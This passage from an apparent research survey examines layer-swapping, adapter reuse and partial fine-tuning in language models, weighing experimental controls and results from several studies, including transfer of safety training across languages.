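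Garcia's numerical results don't apply to swaps between tasks, because both methods put a layer at a depth where it wasn't trained. In the Pythia models, the difference between replacement and interchange grew during training, from 0.035 to 0.263 in one model, and layers probably became more specialised for their own positions. A swap between tasks avoids this problem because it keeps each module at its original depth. Garcia also measured whether layers do similar work on general text, which is weak evidence about where a model keeps its knowledge of laptops.

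Replacement resembles an adapter swap more closely than the other method does. The swap removes the restaurant module and puts the laptop module in its place, so the result combines the effects of both changes.

### Why the wrong layer can stand out

Co-adaptation can make a swap cause damage unrelated to the task. Dankers and Titov limited this problem by using a donor and host that started from the same pretrained weights, saw the examples in the same order and had the same labels for 85% of them. Laptop and restaurant modules have much less in common, so the clean results with false labels don't guarantee an equally clean swap between tasks.

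A transplanted module also receives inputs it did not receive in training. The laptop module was trained on laptop examples, but after the swap it processes restaurant examples, through shared modules that have changed since it was trained. Its output could be meaningless even if its weights contain the right vocabulary.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* reports a similar difficulty with models that follow misleading hints such as "I think the answer is B". Copying some of the weights of six attention heads from a base model into its fine-tuned version barely changed how often the fine-tuned model gave the hinted answer (0.80 of prompts before, 0.81 to 0.82 after). Because the six heads still read activations from the fine-tuned model's other layers, the paper concludes only that these weights don't carry the difference between the models.

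They also checked that copying weights could have an effect in this setup. Copying the feed-forward blocks of the first two layers from the fine-tuned model into the base model raised the share from 0.21 to 0.57. Without such a positive control, a swap that changes nothing could just mean that the method is too weak.

Important modules can look unimportant when other layers compensate for them, as in the adapter ablations on BERT. In GPT-2-Medium, Garcia found that removing layers 6, 14 and 16 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which add up to 17.0%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%. Garcia attributes the difference to each removal disturbing the activations that later layers depend on, so that the next removal raises perplexity more.

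A late module can have an inflated effect because it is close to the output, but for false labels, position seems to have inflated the effect of the early layers instead. Dankers and Titov found that the activations of mislabelled examples moved gradually from the true class towards the false one as they passed through the network. Replacing the lower six layers prevented this shift on every task, while replacing the upper six prevented it on only a few. On some tasks, the examples had moved most of the way before they reached the upper layers.

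Depth alone can therefore make either early or late layers look more important, depending on what the module does. One way to measure this in GPT-2 would be to add random noise of the same relative size to the activations at each layer in turn. If noise at layer 11 also reduced restaurant similarity much more than noise at layer 3, at least part of the late peak would come from the network's sensitivity at that depth.

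### Controls for a module swap

The same study of misleading hints has controls worth copying. Its main experiment compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of a model, from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made the model more susceptible to hints. Both checkpoints read the same prompt, and the researchers replaced one checkpoint's attention patterns in six middle layers with those of the other, the donor. They did this in two model families, Tulu and OLMo.

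To calculate the share of the difference that the exchange transferred, they used the same method as for the gain kept in a layer swap, but replaced accuracy with how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong answer.

Suppose this amount is 0.20 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.28 in the later one. If the exchange raises it to 0.26 in the earlier checkpoint, it has transferred 0.06 of the 0.08 difference, a share of 0.75.

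The simplest control is a self-swap, which uses the same procedure to give a checkpoint its own attention patterns. This should change nothing, and on a test prompt it reproduced the original output scores to four decimal places. In GPT-2, the experimenter would remove the restaurant module and reinsert it with the code that normally inserts the laptop module. With greedy decoding, the text should be identical, and any difference would indicate a fault such as a module in the wrong layer.

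The researchers also ran the exchange in both directions. The share transferred was almost the same each way, at about 0.72 for Tulu and 0.61 for OLMo. Each checkpoint moved towards the other, so one became more susceptible to hints and the other less. General damage would probably not have opposite effects on two such similar models. The models also still answered correctly without a hint.

To test whether the middle layers were special, the researchers exchanged patterns in other sets of layers as controls. They had decided in advance that the middle layers must transfer more than twice as much as the strongest control. In Tulu, the middle layers did not meet this threshold, because two random sets that included layer 18 (17 in the paper's numbering) transferred 0.63 to 0.74, as much as the middle layers did. Layer 18 contains an attention head that strongly influences the answer.

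The researchers then drew 20 new sets for each family that avoided layer 18, the middle layers and the other layers already known to matter. All 80 results were below 0.3 in magnitude. This is good evidence that swapping six arbitrary layers is not enough. The test isn't fully independent, though, because they had discovered the role of layer 18 on the same questions. On two further types of hint, one random set in Tulu reached 0.47, close to the weakest clear result for the middle layers (0.48).

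Random layers are a fair control only if the swap changes them about as much as it changes the layers being tested. If two checkpoints have nearly identical attention patterns in some layer, swapping those patterns can have little effect, whatever the layer's role. The researchers had a similar problem when they strengthened or weakened attention to the hint. Changing the control layers could close at most 43% of the attention gap the researchers were trying to match, so they didn't count those layers as a fair comparison.

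Exchanging attention patterns also has an advantage over moving weights, because the donor computes its patterns within its own complete network. An adapter experiment could do the same by running the laptop and restaurant models on the same text and inserting the laptop adapter's output into the restaurant model. If that changed the predictions as much as moving the adapter's weights, the effect would probably not be due to unfamiliar activations from the restaurant model's other layers.

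Two more controls would suit the swap between laptops and restaurants. They work best with the design suggested earlier, in which each task has its own full set of adapters. The table shows what each module would test when swapped into one layer of the restaurant model.

| Module inserted | What it would rule out if it had little effect |
|---|---|
| The model's own restaurant module | A fault in the swapping procedure |
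| A restaurant module from another random seed | Damage from separating modules that trained together |
| A module from a third task, such as describing hotels | An effect that any other task's module would produce |

The restaurant module from another seed was trained on the same task but not with these neighbours. Suppose it lowered the restaurant score by 10 points at layer 11 and by 1 point at layer 3. The laptop module lowered it by 14.7 and 1.4 points, so if the two effects simply add up, the change of task would account for only 4.7 and 0.4 points. Most of the late peak would then come from the poor fit between the module and its neighbours.

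This subtraction may remove too much. Two training runs can divide the same knowledge differently among the layers, so a restaurant module from another seed might lack something that the layers around it need. The remaining effect would then be a conservative estimate.

The hotel module would be most useful for explaining the puzzling result at layer 1, where the laptop module raised similarity to laptop descriptions by 12.9 points. Ideally, the hotel data would use the same notation and lowercase style as the laptop data. If the hotel module then raised the laptop score by nearly as much, the gain would mostly come from the shared style. If it had little effect, the gain would more likely come from something specific to laptops. Likewise, if the hotel module lowered the restaurant score at layer 11 as much as the laptop module did, the loss would not depend on laptop knowledge.

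Because all these modules would go into the same layer, comparing them would also remove much of the advantage of being close to the output. The comparison would not reveal knowledge that several layers share. To find that, an experimenter would have to swap longer and longer runs of layers, as Dankers and Titov did.

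## Does the layer map predict which modules can be reused?

If a model's lower layers hold little task-specific knowledge, several tasks should be able to share the modules there with little loss in performance. Zhang and colleagues' method tests this by choosing, for each layer of GPT-2, whether a new task needs its own adapter. For restaurant descriptions, it added adapters mainly in the upper layers, roughly where swaps had changed the vocabulary most. But when the tasks were similar, sharing every adapter worked almost as well. Experiments on larger models also suggest that it is sometimes worth training layers that aren't worth keeping afterward.

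### Choosing between old and new modules

Zhang and colleagues begin each new task with a decision stage. Suppose layer $\ell$ already has $k$ modules from earlier tasks. They add a new one, run all $k+1$ on the same input and pass on a weighted average of the results:

$$h_\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}\lambda_{i,\ell}\,M_{i,\ell}(o_\ell),\qquad \lambda_{i,\ell}=\frac{e^{c_{i,\ell}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k+1}e^{c_{j,\ell}}}.$$

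Here $o_\ell$ is the output of the frozen attention or feed-forward block, and $M_{i,\ell}$ is module $i$'s adapter network at that point. For six passes through the new task's data, training adjusts only $c_{i,\ell}$ and the new modules. The method then selects the module with the largest weight $\lambda$ in each layer. A second stage trains the selected modules, including any old ones, and uses replay to preserve performance on earlier tasks.

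The starting values favour reuse. Each old module starts with $c_{i,\ell}=c$ and the new one with $-c$, so an old module's initial weight is $e^{2c}$ times the new one's. With one old module and $c=0.05$, a typical value for similar tasks, the old module's weight starts at 0.525 and the new one's at 0.475.

When Zhang and colleagues removed this small head start by starting all the values at zero on one sequence of five description tasks, the adapters grew from 2.24 to 7.09 million parameters, or from about 15 modules to 48. The average score fell from 66.1 to 64.2. Whether the method adds a module depends on how strongly it favours reuse, so a new module doesn't prove that the old ones were unusable in that layer.

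The decision stage also measures only how useful a module is for the new task. It keeps the old modules frozen, so it can't measure how much sharing would reduce performance on an old task.

### Where the new modules went

Zhang and colleagues show the choices for one sequence, which includes two collections of restaurant descriptions. One is E2E, which was used in the swap experiment, and the other uses the same notation as the hotel, laptop and television data.

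| Task, in order | Layers with new modules | Modules reused |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 1–12 | None |
| Restaurants (E2E) | 6, 8, 9, 10, 11 | Hotel modules in the other seven layers |
| Restaurants (other collection) | None | All twelve hotel modules |
| Laptops | 9, 10, 11 | The E2E module in layer 6, hotel modules elsewhere |
| Televisions | None | All twelve modules of the laptop task |

The five tasks needed 20 modules in total, compared with 60 for separate sets.

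These choices partly match the swap results. Swaps in layers 6 to 12 lowered restaurant similarity by 6.8 to 14.7 points, compared with at most 3.9 in layers 1 to 5, and all five new E2E modules are in layers 6 to 12. Five layers picked at random would all be in that range only 2.7% of the time. But this is a single sequence that the researchers chose as an illustration, and its first task was hotels, whereas the swap used laptops.

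The match is also only approximate. Layers 7 and 12 kept their hotel modules, although swaps there had lowered performance by 8.8 and 12.9 points. One possible reason is that a swapped module gets no further training, while a reused one is trained further on the new task. A large swap effect shows that two trained modules differ, but one module may still be able to learn both tasks.

The third task's texts describe restaurants, but the method reused the hotel modules in every layer and none of the modules it had just added for E2E restaurants. The hotel data share their notation and style with the third task's data, and this seems to have mattered more than the subject. The late modules in the swap experiment may likewise hold much of the E2E style as well as words for pubs and prices.

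### What sharing costs

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on four sequences of similar tasks, which all involve descriptions, and four sequences of dissimilar tasks, which mix descriptions with database queries, news summaries or dialogue. The table shows average final scores and the number of adapter parameters.

| Adapters | Similar tasks | Parameters | Dissimilar tasks | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
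| A separate set for each task | 64.2 | 8.95M | 59.3 | 8.95M |
| Separate sets without layers 1–3 | 63.9 | 6.71M | 58.8 | 6.71M |
| One set shared by all tasks | 65.7 | 1.79M | 56.2 | 1.79M |
| Chosen in the decision stage | 66.0 | 2.44M | 60.1 | 6.60M |

Leaving the first three layers without adapters reduced performance by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. This supports the prediction that low layers need little task-specific training and agrees with the *AdapterDrop* results for language-understanding tasks.

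The results support the prediction for upper layers less well. On similar tasks, one shared set of modules scored only 0.3 points below the chosen modules, which is about how much Qin and colleagues found scores to vary between random seeds. Upper-layer modules can evidently serve several description tasks too, even though swapping them changes the vocabulary a lot.

Sharing all modules hurt performance on dissimilar tasks, but mostly on those that weren't description tasks. In one sequence, the shared set scored 16.5 on news summaries, compared with 27.8 for the chosen modules, and 52.5 on database queries, compared with 62.9. On the two description tasks, the methods differed by at most 0.3 points.

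The separate sets are an imperfect comparison because they were trained without replay or the extra objective of generating examples. Adding that objective raises their scores to 64.3 and 59.6, which leaves the chosen modules ahead by 1.7 and 0.5 points. On similar tasks, most of this lead comes from sharing and replay, since the fully shared set also has it.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the layer map itself, which would require adding the same number of new modules in low or random layers for comparison. Their scores show that mixing shared and private modules works well, but not that the private ones have to be in layers 8 to 11.

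### Combining a language model with a mathematics model

Reuse is harder when the layers come from two separately trained models and the result has to keep both skills. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, tried this with the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned one copy on mathematics problems in English, and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They wanted a model that could do mathematics in those languages without training on any mathematics examples written in them.

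The researchers first reset the first five and last two layers of the mathematics model to their original weights, and the model kept its improvement. Since it didn't need its changes to those layers, they replaced the outer layers with ones from a language model. The settings that worked replaced three to five layers at the bottom and at most two at the top. Averaging the two models' layers where they met, to smooth the transition, gave no significant benefit.

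The next table shows accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. Each figure is an average, over three training runs for a fine-tuned model and over nine pairs for a combination.

| Language | Original model | Language model | Mathematics model | Layers combined, default setting | Layers combined, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
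| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

The abstract reports a 10% gain over the separate models and other ways of merging them, but the averages across the four languages show a much smaller gain. The mathematics model and the default combination both average 32.7, and the best setting averages 33.7. The combination clearly helped in Swahili and Telugu, where the original model was weakest, but hurt performance in Japanese. The researchers suggest that the method helps most in languages where the model is weak, and note that their Japanese models had improved little in training.

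The reset is better evidence about layers than the combined scores are. It is also another case where the size of a weight change was misleading. In one mathematics model whose changes Bandarkar and colleagues chart in full, the last two layers were among the most widely changed, but the model didn't need those changes.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) repeated the method with four models and three languages. Average accuracy rose from 19.0% to 21.5%, compared with 20.4% for training one model on both kinds of data. They also ran the control that the GPT-2 study lacks. On English problems, training only the middle layers raised accuracy from 78.4% to 79.8%, while training only the outer twelve lowered it to 78.2%. The difference is in the direction the layer map predicts, but it is only 1.6 points.

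### Transferring safety training to other languages

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (January 2026) applies the same idea to refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu made them more likely to give unsafe answers. The researchers replaced some layers in the fine-tuned models with layers from a model they had trained on 2,000 English safety examples.

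Instead of fixing the layers in advance, they chose them by relative weight change. For each layer, or for each attention or feed-forward block, let $r_m=\lVert\Delta W_m\rVert/\lVert W_m\rVert$ be the size of the change relative to the original weights. The module's share of the total change is

$$p_m=\frac{r_m}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

They computed this share separately for the safety model and the language model. If the two shares differed by more than 0.001, they took the module from the model with the larger share. Otherwise they averaged the two versions. With 32 layers the average share is about 0.031, so even a slight difference was enough for them to choose one module over the other.

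The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the four languages. Each cell has two figures because two language models judged the answers.

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53.9 / 37.8 | 51.9 / 32.3 |
| Fixed choice of layers | 31.5 / 21.2 | 40.0 / 21.5 |
| Automatic choice of layers | 31.4 / 18.7 | 38.1 / 21.5 |
| Automatic choice of blocks | 31.4 / 19.3 | 39.4 / 21.8 |
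| Safety model | 24.2 / 16.0 | 41.3 / 21.6 |

Safety training clearly survives the transfer, but choosing layers automatically is little better than using the fixed choice, and choosing blocks separately brings no further improvement on average. The judges agreed with human labels on only 85.5% and 77.0% of a sample.

In Llama, the language model had changed most in the outer layers and the safety model in the middle ones, a pattern similar to the one for mathematics. The pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili, and in Qwen3. The researchers take this as a reason to choose layers separately for each language. In Bengali, however, Llama gave unsafe answers less often with the fixed choice of layers than with automatic selection, according to both judges (27.3% against 31.2%, and 23.2% against 24.8%).

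In tests of different fixed choices in Bengali, taking the bottom 6, 8 or 10 layers from the language model gave 19.3%, 22.6% and 28.3% unsafe answers, averaged over three choices for the top layers. Taking the top 2, 4 or 6 layers from it gave 23.7%, 22.2% and 24.1%, averaged over the choices for the bottom layers. Layers 7 to 10 therefore seem to matter for safety, while layers 27 to 30 can come from either model. These figures come from one language and one judge.

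### Training only some of the layers

A layer map might also show where to put new training. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests this by dividing OLMo2 models into five equal segments and training LoRA adapters in only some of them. The same paper found the largest weight changes in the last layers. The scores are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model size | All layers | Best choice of segments | Score |
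|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28% | Second fifth from the input | 37.5% |
| 13 billion | 27% | Middle three fifths | 30% |
| 32 billion | 29% | Second and third fifths | 32% |

The paper calls the best segment in the 7-billion-parameter model "upper-middle", but by its own notation the segment lies in the lower half. Training only the last fifth worked badly, giving 13.5% in the 1-billion-parameter model compared with 19% for all layers. In a finer test that divided the 13-billion-parameter model into ten segments, accuracy at recognising toxic text was 45.0% for the first segment, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last.

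The large gain in the 7-billion-parameter model calls for some caution because the researchers compared the best of several segment choices with a single baseline, which favours the segments. The best segments also differ between model sizes, and the smallest of the three models in the table has the highest score, so the training setup may matter as much as depth. The poor result for the last layers is more consistent.

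In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further and recommend training the lower half of a network and freezing the upper half. In their measurements, the probability of the model's eventual answer changed most in deep layers, while shallow layers were more sensitive to disturbance. They concluded that the deep layers carry out the task and need protecting. To test this, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text and gave it two Chinese knowledge tests, C-Eval and CMMLU.

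| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Upper half only | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Lower half only | 29.4% | 28.3% |

Guessing would give 25% on these four-option tests, so two of the three models had learned almost nothing that the tests could detect. Wu and colleagues report no variation over five repetitions, but they repeated only the evaluation, not the training. They also give no score for the model before the extra training. The lower half may simply be safer to change, rather than the best place for new knowledge.

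Wu and colleagues' advice seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 method, which puts new modules in upper layers. Both assume that late layers strongly influence the answer, but they handle the old weights differently. Zhang and colleagues keep the old late modules and give the new task its own, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues use a single set of weights for everything, so any change to the late layers affects what the model could already do.

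### Why the best place to train can differ from where the knowledge ends up

Bandarkar and Peng made the most direct comparison. They trained on English mathematics problems, either freezing some layers throughout or training every layer and then resetting those same ones, so both methods left changes in the same layers. With three sensible choices of layers, freezing gave 79.4%, 79.8% and 79.7%, and resetting gave 79.8%, 79.8% and 80.0%.

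These differences are tiny, but the difference is larger for the combined language and mathematics models. They averaged 21.5% when all layers of both source models had been trained, and 20.4% when only the layers each would contribute had been trained. With LoRA, the averages were 20.8% and 20.0%. Training the layers that were later discarded had improved the layers that were kept.

This is surprising, because freezing should have the advantage. Let $\Delta_S$ be the changes to the layers that the experimenter keeps, $\Delta_R$ the changes to the rest, and $L$ the training loss. If full training ends at $(\Delta_S^*,\Delta_R^*)$, resetting gives the loss $L(\Delta_S^*,0)$. A perfect search with the other layers frozen could always do at least as well:

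$$\min_{\Delta_S}L(\Delta_S,0)\le L(\Delta_S^*,0).$$

If resetting still gives better answers to new problems, then either training with frozen layers failed to find the best solution, or the solution it found fit the training examples but worked less well on new ones. Bandarkar and Peng favour the first explanation. They argue that extra adjustable weights make a good solution easier to find, even if the final model doesn't need them, and they saw training progress slightly more slowly when they froze layers. They compare this to pruning, where removing weights from a trained network works better than removing the same weights before training.

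Training more parameters doesn't always help, though. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, training only the lower half reached a lower training loss than training everything, although full training could in principle have found the same solution. The optimization process must partly explain this result too. All three runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the others.

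Large weight changes were a poor guide in the layer swaps, and they may partly reflect a layer's position. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* suggests that the last layers change most because the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it passes back through earlier layers. This would help explain why training only the last layers gives poor results.

Research on editing facts had already separated these questions. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate each of 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J recalled correctly. This method adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The researchers then changed the weights of one feed-forward block to make the model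 give a different answer.

The tracing result explained only 1.6% of the variation in how well an edit worked, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%. The last layer may account for much of that 94.7%, because edits in every other tested layer achieved on average more than 96% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability. Edits can therefore easily override a fact from layers where tracing finds little sign of it.
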